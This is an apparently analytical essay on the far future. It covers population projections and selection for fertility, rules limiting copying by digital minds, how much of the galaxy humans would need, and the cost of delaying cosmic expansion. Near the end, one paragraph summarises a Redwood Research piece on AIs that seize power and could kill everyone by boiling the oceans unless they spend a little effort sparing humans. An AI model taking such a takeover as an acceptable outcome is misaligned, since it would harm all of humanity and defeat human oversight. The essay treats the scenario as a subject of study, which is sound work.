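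Few population projections go much further than 2100, but Samir KC at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, has made some that run to 2300. According to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), his central scenario assumes that women will eventually have 1.75 children on average, and it has 4.2 billion people in 2300, 58 percent fewer than in 2100. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

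Populations can also shrink exponentially. If the population kept shrinking after 2300 at the average rate of KC's central scenario, the last person would die about 5,000 years later. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that a small population is more vulnerable to extinction. The government of a preserve with such low fertility would have to encourage births, and a single planet would provide more room than its people could use. *Long-term population projections* finds that the size at which the population stabilizes is very sensitive to the year in which fertility starts to return to replacement.

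### The argument from selection

Several authors argue that low fertility can't last because people who want large families leave more descendants. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this into a model. Let $f$ be the average number of children per woman, $\theta$ the average number of children in the family that a child grows up in, and $h^2$ the *heritability* of fertility, the part of its variation that comes from genes. From one generation to the next, fertility changes by

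$$\Delta f = h^2(\theta - f)$$

The average number of children in a child's family, $\theta$, is larger than the average number of children per woman, $f$, because larger families account for more of the children and childless women are counted only in $f$. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce, so $\theta = f + 1$. If women have 1.8 children on average, the average child comes from a family with 2.8 children.

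Studies of twins and families in countries with low birth rates mostly put the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. In their median projection, fertility at the end of the century is then 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 under the UN method they started from. The population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5 percent chance of leveling off by then.

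The model can't hold for long, though. Since $\theta - f$ is always 1, fertility rises by 0.3 children every generation, and after 3,000 years women would each have 30 more children than they do now. The true heritability may also be lower. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, which would make fertility rise half as fast.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that children often live differently from their parents. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have $F$ daughters each, and a fraction $p$ of the daughters grow up to want large families too. If nobody joins the group from outside, it shrinks whenever

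$$p \times F < 1$$

If women in a high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters and 80 percent of those daughters stay in the group, each woman is replaced by only 0.96 women in the next generation, so the group shrinks even though its families are well above replacement size. Arenberg and colleagues show that the whole population can still shrink when some daughters of low-fertility women switch to the high-fertility group.

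They also find that fertility is falling among the groups that have the most children. It fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they defined by region, religion, education and type of settlement. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

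*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model in which parents work to pass on their culture. In its simulations, groups with many children and high retention (a high $p$) gain share until the total population grows again. Hanson has taken both sides on Overcoming Bias. In *Future Fertility*, he expects selection to be powerful as long as society stays competitive and lacks strong central coordination. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that selection would start working now when it didn't rescue the declining Greek and Roman empires. A coauthor of the heritability paper replied there that the question was fair and needed more research.

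Arenberg and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument for the next century or two. The evidence that even high-fertility groups are having fewer children is strong, and no one has yet seen selection reverse a national decline. But a preserve would have to last far longer, and over thousands of years it takes very little to restart growth. If everyone else died out and a single community of 100,000 people kept growing by 1 percent a year, it would fill the Milky Way only 1,100 years later than eight billion people growing at the same rate.

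The reassuring evidence also doesn't apply to uploads. A daughter may reject her mother's way of life, but if an upload wants to make copies of itself, an exact copy will start out wanting to do the same. For such an upload, $p$ starts close to 1 and $F$ can be as large as the hardware allows.

Longer lives would also affect population growth among biological people. If nobody died and every couple had 1.75 children, each generation would be seven eighths the size of the one before, and the total population would level off at eight times the first generation. With exactly two children per couple, the population would grow by the same number of people every generation. At ten billion more people every 30 years, this linear growth would take 7.5 trillion years to fill the Milky Way.

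### Rules that would limit reproduction

Most people today would consider a legal limit on having children a serious violation of liberty. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this view depends on humans reproducing slowly. They think societies would restrict reproduction if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, because even a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. They conclude that it may be acceptable to limit reproduction by minds that can multiply this fast.

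A **cap on numbers** is the most direct rule. The government would issue a fixed quota of permits, perhaps with a new one whenever somebody died. Merely slowing growth would not be enough. If eight billion people grew at a constant percentage rate and took ten trillion years to fill the galaxy, they could add only about one person every 47 years at first. The government would also have to count everyone. A single uncounted upload that doubled every month would have ten billion copies in less than three years and could fill a star's entire capacity in seven. A central government could not respond in time across a galaxy, so each star system would need its own inspectors with control over its computers.

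Under a **fixed allotment per founder**, the government would divide the galaxy once and let people have as many descendants as they liked. Ten billion founders would get about 25 stars each. A family that grew would shrink only its own members' shares, while a founder with no children would keep all 25 stars. If every couple had three children and divided its property equally among them, each heir would own less than one star after eight generations. After about 140 generations, or roughly 4,200 years, each heir would have less power than the average person uses today.

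This rule needs no limit on births, but the government would have to protect old property claims forever and refuse to help people whose ancestors were careless, even though those people had no say in the matter. It could not offer a basic income to everyone, because a fast-growing family would soon absorb the whole budget. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an equal payment to humans and digital minds would fall below what a human needs to live on. If every copy had a vote, the largest families could also vote to redistribute the stars. To prevent this, Shulman and Bostrom suggest making people share their voting power with the copies they create.

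A **charge for copying** would leave the decision to each person and make parents bear its consequences. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs. If the bond is in money, and a growing economy can always afford it, it only slows population growth. Cutting growth from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would delay the date when the galaxy fills up from 2,700 to 26,500 years from now, still a tiny fraction of the stars' lifetime. If every new upload instead needs a permanent claim on 40 watts of some star's output, the number of uploads around a Sun-like star can never exceed Bostrom's $10^{25}$. The charge then works as a population cap with claims that people can trade. The government would have to keep an accurate register of who owned which watts and prevent anyone from pledging the same ones twice.

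All of these rules are vulnerable to people who break them. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias objected that uploads could not keep wages up by agreeing not to copy themselves, because one member who broke the agreement could supply the market with copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wage laws could raise uploads' pay but could also put the places that enacted them at a disadvantage. If a preserve were divided into competing states, each state would gain workers by relaxing its limits on copying, so the limits would have to bind the whole preserve.

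Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to keep such an arrangement stable is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve it and who design their successors to want the same. They worry that engineering people's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong, as many would object to parents who did this to their children. But they note that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and that a digital mind, unlike a child, may have no hidden desires that the engineered ones would suppress.

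## Whether people would be content with a small share

If the people in a preserve keep their population at ten billion, each of them will have between 10 and 40 stars. Whether they would be content with that depends on what kinds of things they want.

Many wants can be fully met with limited resources. Someone who wants good health, interesting work and time with friends needs a certain amount of energy and matter, and more adds very little. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call such values *resource-satiable*. In one of their examples, a basic income, if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger (about six doublings), 5 percent of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. A rich enough state could likewise give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1 percent of its output. Whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent would then matter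 much less than whether it gave anything. The paper calls this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

Other wants are *linear*, meaning that their satisfaction grows in proportion to resources. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, for example, gets twice as much from two galaxies as from one. Still other wants are *positional*, meaning that people want more than others have. Someone with a positional want could be content with one star if everybody else had half a star, but not with a thousand galaxies if a neighbor had two thousand.

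### Three value curves

To see how much the shape of a person's wants matters, let $x$ be the power available to humanity. Let $E$ be the sunlight reaching the Earth, $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts, and $U$ the light of all the stars in the affectable universe, $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts. Give $E$ a value of 0 and $U$ a value of 1. Here are a bounded curve, a logarithmic one and a linear one that all fit these endpoints:

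$$V_{\text{bounded}} = \frac{1 - E/x}{1 - E/U} \qquad V_{\text{log}} = \frac{\ln(x/E)}{\ln(U/E)} \qquad V_{\text{linear}} = \frac{x - E}{U - E}$$

The Milky Way emits $2 \times 10^{20}$ times as much light as the Earth receives from the Sun, and the affectable universe emits $2 \times 10^{29}$ times as much. On the logarithmic curve, the Milky Way is therefore worth 69 percent as much as the whole affectable universe ($\ln(2 \times 10^{20}) / \ln(2 \times 10^{29}) = 46.7 / 67.5$).

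| Humanity has | Bounded | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Sun | 99.99999995% | 32% | $10^{-20}$ |
| The Milky Way | All but $5 \times 10^{-21}$ | 69% | $10^{-9}$ |
| The affectable universe | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose people could choose between the Milky Way for certain and a gamble that yields the whole affectable universe if they win and only the Earth's sunlight if they lose. Someone with the logarithmic curve should refuse the gamble unless the chance of winning is above 69 percent. Someone with the linear curve should accept any chance better than one in a billion, and someone with the bounded curve should refuse this gamble at almost any odds.

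The 69 percent is fairly robust. If the Milky Way's share of the starlight is $10^{-10}$, as the star counts suggest, it drops to 67 percent. If rivals confine the optimizer to the smallest domain that Hanson and colleagues consider, it rises to about 83 percent. But the logarithmic curve is odd because it makes every tenfold increase worth the same. Going from one galaxy to the whole affectable universe would be as big an improvement as going from the sunlight that reaches the Earth to half the Sun's output. I doubt many people's wants are like that, though it is hard to be sure about wants nobody has had the chance to act on.

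The bounded curve doesn't guarantee that a small preserve would be enough either. The version above reaches half its maximum at only twice the Earth's sunlight. If a person instead needed a thousand galaxies to get half of everything they wanted, one galaxy would provide only about 0.1 percent of it. A small share is therefore enough only if people's wants level off early on a cosmic scale.

### Evidence from money

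Surveys of income and well-being often find a logarithmic pattern, in which equal percentage increases in income go with roughly equal increases in how well people say their lives are going. The amounts people say they want are more bounded. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less.

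Giving everyone the income from a $10 million fortune would take only a small part of the energy available in a protected human domain. At a 5 percent return, that income is $500,000 a year. World output was about $81 trillion in 2017, according to Bostrom and colleagues, so at today's energy use the economy needs roughly a quarter of a watt for each dollar of yearly output. Ten billion people with $500,000 a year each would need about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ watts, less than 1 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

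However, between 8 and 39 percent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get. These people tended to value power and success. According to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a summary from CUSP, a British research center on sustainable prosperity, the largest amount offered was $100 billion, which would have made them the richest person in the world. Some may therefore have wanted to be richer than everyone else rather than to have unlimited wealth. Economists responded by citing studies by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, which used American data from 1975 to 1991 to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno object that the studies drew this conclusion from highly selective subsets of the data, and they reanalyze the full set of 11,865 people.

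This evidence supports only weak conclusions about galaxies. The incomes in such surveys span a few powers of ten, while the value curves span 29. Even at the bottom of the curves, each of ten billion people has 8,000 times as much power as the average person uses today, so the data don't overlap with the range that matters. Survey answers on a scale from 0 to 10 also can't show whether well-being has an upper limit, because the scale itself has one. People who chose $10 million were presumably imagining a life of normal length.

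### Wants that might never run out

A longer life is probably the most serious candidate for a personal want whose value keeps rising in proportion to resources. The LessWrong post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) makes this argument against a scenario in which wealthy people buy up other people's galaxies. The post accepts that people soon stop caring about extra floor space in a mansion, but argues that the number of years someone can live is nearly proportional to the negentropy they control, so a person with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand.

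The Sun will give off about $10^{44}$ joules of light over its lifetime, enough to run one of Bostrom's 40-watt uploads for $10^{35}$ years if someone could store the energy. Ten such stars could sustain an inhabitant of the preserve for $10^{36}$ years. More stars would provide proportionally more years, but the extra years would not necessarily be as valuable. Someone could reasonably think that $10^{36}$ years is enough, or that it is terrible to die after $10^{36}$ years when $10^{46}$ were possible. I don't see how anyone could settle this in advance.

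William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give stranger examples in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether people with different values could achieve a very good future. A person might want identical blissful copies of themselves, galaxies to collect, ever more shrines to their own image, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If two rivals each want the most, no preserve is large enough to satisfy both, and a smaller one would serve them about as well as a larger one.

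People with modest needs could still want more resources for safety. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that a society with access to resources in space could quickly far outgrow one without it, leaving the smaller society powerless in a conflict. The optimizer would have about ten billion times the resources of a one-galaxy preserve, and still about ten million times those of a thousand-galaxy preserve. People's safety would therefore have to come from the optimizer's goals rather than from a somewhat larger share.

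### Dividing resources with super-beneficiaries

The only reason given so far for keeping people's share small is that the optimizer could do more good with the rest. Shulman and Bostrom's work on super-beneficiaries explains why other beings might have a strong claim to the rest. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from people's sacrifices than those people lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be real examples.

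Digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources if they needed less energy to live. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life, which is a strong argument for giving the energy to them when it is scarce. Digital minds could also be designed to be easy to satisfy. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist is already as well off as it can be. Many people would deny that this counts as a good life, and some theories exclude such preferences as unreasonable.

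An EA Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, points out that the paper seems to treat two cases as one: a single being that gets more well-being from resources than any human can (a "utility monster"), and a very large number of ordinary beings. The difference doesn't matter to a utilitarian, who counts only the total well-being, but I think it matters to everyone else. A person who feels no duty to give resources to a utility monster may still believe in equal treatment, and equal treatment alone would leave humans with almost nothing if they were a tiny minority.

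Shulman and Bostrom would give humans 0.01 percent of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. On the logarithmic curve, this is 86 percent as good for humans as having everything. Their own figure is more than 90 percent, which assumes that human wants are satisfied slightly faster than the curve implies. They defend such a reserve by comparing it to the protection societies already give minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

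In later work, Bostrom and Shulman list three minimum levels for humanity and say that the case for each is plausible but weaker than for the one before. First, everybody should get a "fantastically good life". Second, everybody should get at least a quadrillionth ($10^{-15}$) of all accessible resources, if no aliens have a claim to them. Third, present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 percent. The table compares these with the other divisions for ten billion people, assuming 20 billion galaxies and Ord's lower figure of $10^{21}$ stars.

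| Humanity's part | Galaxies | Stars per person | Value on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 1 | 10 | 69% |
| A quadrillionth per person | 200,000 | 1 million | 83% |
| 0.01 percent | 2 million | 10 million | 86% |
| 10 percent | 2 billion | 10 billion | 97% |
| Everything | 20 billion | 100 billion | 100% |

One galaxy probably meets the first of these minimum levels, but it is about 100,000 times too small for the quadrillionth. Bostrom and Shulman present their figures tentatively and don't derive them, but two of the three would give humanity much more than the single galaxy Bostrom suggested in 2014.

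### Bargains between satiable and linear views

If some people have satiable wants and others value resources linearly, both can get nearly everything they want. In the example in Forethought's essay, which is almost the same as Bostrom's, most people turn the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, and a smaller group of total utilitarians gets all the other galaxies. Each side gives up little that it values, because the majority has little use for a second galaxy and the utilitarians lose only one out of billions.

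Two groups with linear values have much less to offer each other. Suppose one wants as many blissful minds as possible, the other wants as many works of art as possible, and each controls half the galaxies. When one side hands over a galaxy, it loses as large a fraction of its goal as the other side gains. Both can still gain by producing a *hybrid good* that they both value, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a good is unlikely to exist when each side wants something very specific. An earlier essay of theirs, *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. If that is right, a hybrid good will usually fall outside that range for both sides.

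Similar values don't necessarily make it easier to compromise. Two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods may find it harder to reach a deal with each other than with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

A preserve for humans therefore looks easy to agree on as long as humans are the satiable party, but the people who agree to it now may not stay satiable. At first, a little wealth greatly improves someone's health and comfort. Once they have all the comfort they can use, their remaining wants are ones that resources satisfy slowly or never. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a bargain struck before people become rich could give them most of what they want, and that they would be much harder to satisfy afterward. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that people would *remain* content with one galaxy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest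 that AI "treaty bots" could enforce agreements permanently. These might protect the preserve from the optimizer, but they would also hold people to the bargain even if they came to regret it.

It is unclear how many people would end up with linear wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If all altruists have linear wants, about one person in ten has them. Billionaires' behavior so far suggests that wealth doesn't turn most people into altruists. At a 5 percent return, their $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year, but they give away about $50 billion a year.

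### Who counts as human

All of this assumes that the preserve has to satisfy a fixed group of people. Uploading makes it hard to say who belongs to that group. Bostrom and Shulman think that an accurate emulation of a person's brain would be conscious, and that the person would survive as the emulation, much as people survive a coma. If so, it would be strange for someone to lose their place in the preserve by uploading.

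Two principles that they propose would extend the group further:

- *Substrate non-discrimination*: two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.
- *Ontogeny non-discrimination*: the same holds for two such beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

Under the second principle, a copy of an upload matters as much as a child born in the usual way. If every copy could also claim a quadrillionth of all resources, $10^{15}$ people would use up the whole affectable universe. By Bostrom's figures, a single star could power ten billion times that many uploads.

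Equal moral status does not have to mean an equal allotment, though. Under a fixed allotment per founder, copies would have to share their founder's stars. The LessWrong post on inequality includes a plan for dividing up space, and when a commenter objected that cloning would break it, the post's author suggested counting all the clones as one entity. Either rule would fix humanity's total claim when the preserve is founded.

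Enhancement is a harder case because it changes how much people can use. An upload could buy more hardware to think faster than a biological person, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that doubling the hardware would at first nearly double its subjective time. They also think that uploaded or enhanced people might share some of the extraordinary pleasures available to super-beneficiaries, though changing a mind that much could mean it was no longer the same person. If people could become full super-beneficiaries and remain themselves, they would produce as much value from a galaxy as the optimizer could, and there would be no reason to confine them to one galaxy.

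A government could avoid this by reserving the galaxy for unmodified biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking carefully at history before privileging humans over minds with equal moral status, since people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. Favoring members of our communities would be less arbitrary, but it might include someone's AI assistant and exclude a human stranger on the other side of the world. It seems better to me to let people change as they like and keep their original allotment. The preserve would then stay small, but it would contain more and more people who could make good use of a bigger one.

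### An equal split as the baseline

How much people give up by accepting a preserve also depends on what they would otherwise have. They lose nothing they have today, since nobody owns any stars. But if everything were split equally among ten billion people, each would get $10^{11}$ stars, about as many as the Milky Way contains, instead of the roughly ten they would get from the preserve.

*If the stars were given out today* divides the stars in proportion to present wealth instead. If the whole affectable universe is available, each dollar gets 4.4 million stars, and people with less than $10,000 each get, on average, about 3 percent as many stars as the Milky Way contains. If only the Milky Way is available, each star corresponds to about $4,500 of wealth, and the same people get an average of 0.16 stars each, which would still provide about three trillion times as much power as humanity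 uses today if the stars are like the Sun. Someone whose wants can be satisfied would have enough under any of these arrangements.

Whether people are entitled to an equal split is a separate question from whether they would be content with less. *On owning galaxies* criticizes the assumption that property rights will survive superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone is owed something because building superintelligence exposes the whole world to risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Fairness therefore requires that she get a commensurate part of the benefits. But this argument doesn't establish whether ten stars would be enough. Bostrom and Shulman also consider giving past generations a part, for example by carrying out their wishes.

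The choice of baseline makes a large difference if people can decide for themselves how much to keep. Suppose everyone received an equal part of the affectable universe and could donate any of it to the optimizer. Those with satiable wants might keep ten stars and give away the rest. If one person in ten had linear wants and kept everything, humanity would hold 10 percent of the reachable stars, a billion times as many as in the Milky Way preserve.

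## What is lost by starting late

Setting aside a preserve is a one-time loss of galaxies for the optimizer, whereas a late start loses it a few more with each year of delay. We can therefore express the loss from a preserve as the length of delay that would lose the same number of galaxies.

### Potential lives per second

Bostrom made the best-known estimate of the cost of delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies around the Local Group, and took it to contain $10^{13}$ stars. At his usual figures of $10^{42}$ operations per second for each star and $10^{17}$ for each mind, the supercluster can run this many minds at once:

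$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

A century has about $3 \times 10^9$ seconds. If each life lasts a century, every second the supercluster stands empty means about $3 \times 10^{28}$ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to $10^{29}$. For biological people, he assumes ten billion per star. That makes $10^{23}$ people at a time and more than $10^{13}$ lives lost per second, about a hundred times the number of people ever born.

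Each second of delay loses a huge number of lives because the supercluster is so large, but that number is a tiny fraction of the total. If the stars shine for another ten billion years, the supercluster could support $10^{46}$ digital lives in all. A second's delay loses about three in every $10^{18}$ of them, and a year's delay loses one in ten billion.

Bostrom's figure measures unused starlight. It does not include the loss of galaxies that move out of reach, because the whole Virgo Supercluster is close enough to stay reachable for tens of billions of years.

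### Galaxies per year

Ord calculates how fast galaxies move out of reach. The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about a light-year per year, so the fraction of its volume that disappears each year is

$$\frac{3}{16.5 \times 10^9} \approx \frac{1}{5.5 \times 10^9}$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. The affectable universe has 17.5 billion galaxies, so this is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. The table gives his percentages for longer delays. The first two rows were added using the same rate, and the galaxy counts are calculated from the 17.5 billion total.

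| Delay | Galaxies lost | Part of the reachable total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 0.00000002% |
| 1,000 years | 3,000 | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 30 million | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 300 million | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 3 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 14 billion | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 in the Local Group | 99.9999997% |

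The figures are rounded, and the integral for the reach of light gives closer to 17 percent for a billion-year delay. The percentages are almost the same for any probe speed above 2 percent of light speed, because a slower probe loses less volume but could also reach less to begin with.

A loss of one part in 5 billion per year should not be surprising. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, so it would be a strange coincidence if, within a human lifetime, a process on that timescale used up much of what remains.

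Ord argues that the relative figure is the one that matters for most decisions, because most of what people could do with an extra year would improve the whole future by some fraction, so the size of the future cancels out. If engineers used the year to make probes faster, increasing the speed by one part in 15 billion would make up for the delay, since by the cube rule it would enlarge the reachable volume by one part in 5 billion.

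### Stars that burn in the meantime

While probes wait to leave, stars everywhere radiate energy that goes unused. How much this adds to the loss from delay depends on the optimizer's energy source.

If the domain can use only starlight, the light wasted during a delay is about as large a loss as the galaxies that move out of reach. The Sun has about five billion years left, so each year it emits about one five-billionth of its remaining light. If every star were like the Sun, counting this wasted light would double the estimated loss from delay. Most stars are smaller and burn far more slowly, but they also produce much less light.

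If the optimizer can instead feed stars to black holes, the waste is negligible. The Sun radiates away $7 \times 10^{-14}$ of its mass each year, and a black hole could turn 5.7 percent of the Sun's mass into light. A year's delay therefore wastes about one part in a trillion of the usable energy, less than a hundredth of what the optimizer loses as galaxies move out of reach.

Ord (2024) makes a more general version of this distinction in *On the value of advancing progress*, which considers what we gain if everything good happens a year sooner. If humanity's end date stays fixed, we gain an extra year at the end, when life may be at its best, but if the end also comes a year sooner, we gain nothing. Starlight is like the first case, because stars burn out at the same time whether or not anyone has arrived to use their light. A store of matter is like the second, because a civilization that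 starts using it a year later can finish a year later. Bostrom's $10^{29}$ lives per second are therefore permanently lost only to the extent that the optimizer depends on light it can't get back.

### The preserve measured in years of delay

For shares well below 1 percent, a preserve with share $s$ costs the optimizer as much as a delay of

$$\tau = \frac{sR}{3c} \approx s \times 5.5 \text{ billion years}$$

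where $R$ is again the reach of light. This formula counts only the galaxies that move out of reach.

The optimizer loses about three galaxies for each year of delay, so reserving the Milky Way, counted as one galaxy, is equivalent to a delay of four months. Measured by number of stars, the Milky Way is worth about two average galaxies, or seven to eight months of delay. Measured by starlight, using Ord's figures, it is worth about 20, or six years.

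The next table does the same for the other preserves mentioned so far, again assuming the frontier moves at almost the speed of light.

| Preserve | Share | Delay with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | $5 \times 10^{-30}$ | A trillionth of a second |
| The Sun | $10^{-20}$ | 2 milliseconds |
| The Milky Way, by galaxy count | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 4 months |
| The Milky Way, by star count | $10^{-10}$ | 7 to 8 months |
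| The Milky Way, by starlight | $10^{-9}$ | 6 years |
| A quadrillionth for each of ten billion people | $10^{-5}$ | 55,000 years |
| 0.01 percent | $10^{-4}$ | 550,000 years |
| 10 percent | 0.1 | Almost 600 million years |

Including Andromeda, so that the preserve survives the merger of the two galaxies, would raise the cost by star count to about three years.

This comparison holds in absolute terms as well as relative ones. Someone who cares about the number of lives a galaxy could support should find a delay of four months (or six years, measured by starlight) as terrible as the loss of the Milky Way. If negotiating for the last galaxy would delay the whole project by a decade, the optimizer would do better to let people keep it.

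Slower probes make the preserve a larger relative loss, because one galaxy is a larger share of what they can reach. At a constant half of light speed, reserving the Milky Way gives up as much as a delay of two and a half years, measured by galaxy count, or 50 years, measured by starlight. At a tenth of light speed, the equivalent delays are about 300 and 6,000 years.

The equivalence also assumes standard cosmology and no rivals. If dark energy fades, no galaxy moves permanently out of reach, and delay wastes only starlight. If there are rivals, a late start loses a larger fraction because they take the frontier first.

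### Launching from inside the preserve

The losses from the preserve and from the delay, which this report has so far treated separately, may be connected, because the first probes have to leave from inside the protected region.

The launch would need little energy relative to the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the energy needed to send a 30-gram replicator, and the rocket that stops it, to every galaxy within reach, including spares for probes that hit dust. The design that needs the most energy, a fusion rocket at 80 percent of light speed, would take the Sun's entire output for six hours. The other designs would take less than two and a half hours of that output.

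Collecting that much sunlight requires a Dyson swarm, which Armstrong and Sandberg would build from Mercury. They start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power goes to launching rock into space, where factories turn it into more collectors, which beam energy back to speed up the digging. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Because growth is exponential, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

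About 100 galaxies would move out of the optimizer's reach during those 31 years, but that delay would occur even without a preserve. If people let the optimizer use Mercury and six hours of the Sun's output, reserving the rest of the Milky Way would cause no further delay. The swarm would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is one part in two billion of the total. People could also limit the optimizer to 1 percent of the Sun's output. It would then need 25 days to collect the same energy, and less than one average galaxy would move out of reach in that time.

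A stricter preserve could put many more galaxies out of the optimizer's reach. Suppose the optimizer may not build anything in the solar system and sends a single probe to the nearest star, 4.25 light-years away, to set up the launch there. Making that trip at close to light speed puts about 14 galaxies out of reach. If the optimizer may not build anywhere in the Milky Way, it could start from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighboring galaxy about 160,000 light-years away. The new sphere of reachable galaxies would have a different center and a radius 160,000 light-years shorter.

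| Rule | Extra delay | Average galaxies lost, besides the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer may use Mercury and six hours of sunlight | None | None |
| It may use 1 percent of the sunlight | 25 days | Less than 1 |
| It must launch from the nearest star | 4 years | 14 |
| It must launch from the Large Magellanic Cloud | 160,000 years | 500,000 |
| It may not launch anything | Permanent | All of them |

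The ban on building in the Milky Way would lose half a million galaxies to protect one. That is only 0.003 percent of the total, but losing them would be foolish because the single probe that such a ban would allow needs little energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for their 5-kilogram antimatter design, one launch would take less than a week of the world's current energy use, if someone could make the antimatter.

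Two complications could make the optimizer's stay longer. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that dust inside the galaxy may make it impractical to launch every probe directly from the Sun. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy, which would add little time on a cosmic scale. A preserve would then have to allow traffic through it and some construction around its edge. The replicators might also be much heavier than 30 grams. At 500 tons, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's whole output. Nobody on Earth would agree to that, so the optimizer would need to use other stars. Sending probes only to clusters of galaxies, and spreading from there, could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

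The optimizer may also lose time by working carefully enough to spare the people living near its construction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers this for AIs that have seized power and care only slightly about humans. Rapid industrial growth would kill everyone by default, for example by boiling the oceans. Avoiding this would delay the AIs, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Redwood Research estimates that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, and expects that preserving the Earth's environment would also use up less than a billionth. Keeping people alive only as uploads might use up a trillionth, which is equivalent to a delay of two days.

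These are guesses, but they fit Ord's rate, at which each year of delay loses a fifth of a billionth of the reachable universe. They also suggest that for a small preserve, nearly all of the optimizer's loss comes from delay. It loses as much by giving up the Sun forever as by starting two milliseconds late, and more than a billion times as much by spending a month working carefully around the Earth.

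### A pause for moral reflection

People might have a better reason to wait than construction safety, which is to work out what is valuable first. Some philosophers have proposed a *long reflection* for this purpose, after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and before it does anything irreversible with the universe. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, collects suggestions for how long it should last, ranging from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

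A thousand years of deliberation would lose about 3,000 galaxies, less than a millionth of the total. That is 160 times the loss from reserving the Milky Way if measured by starlight, and 3,000 times if measured by number of galaxies. A million years would lose 0.02 percent of the total, twice the share Shulman and Bostrom would reserve for humans. Anyone who supports deliberating for either length of time already accepts a much larger loss than Bostrom's preserve would cause.

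A little moral progress would justify the loss from starting late. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a civilization that fills the universe with satisfied desires when only pleasure has value, and so misses almost all the value it could have achieved. If a thousand years of thought raised the chance of avoiding such a mistake by even one in a million, the expected gain would be several times the loss from the delay. According to the essay, AI will probably also make reflection faster, and might fit more progress into a few years than humans could make in a thousand. A five-year delay would lose about 16 galaxies, which together give off slightly less starlight than the Milky Way.

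A reader of the essay replies that reflection is good if it runs alongside expansion, but not if it delays expansion much. Doing both at once is physically possible. If probes left immediately at a constant 99 percent of light speed, a radio message sent a thousand years later would catch up with them 100,000 years after launch. It could reach every galaxy they could, so the probes could gather resources and wait for instructions. Humanity would then lose almost no galaxies by taking time to reflect. But this plan would require self-copying machines that reliably obey a message from home after billions of years, and launching them is itself hard to reverse.

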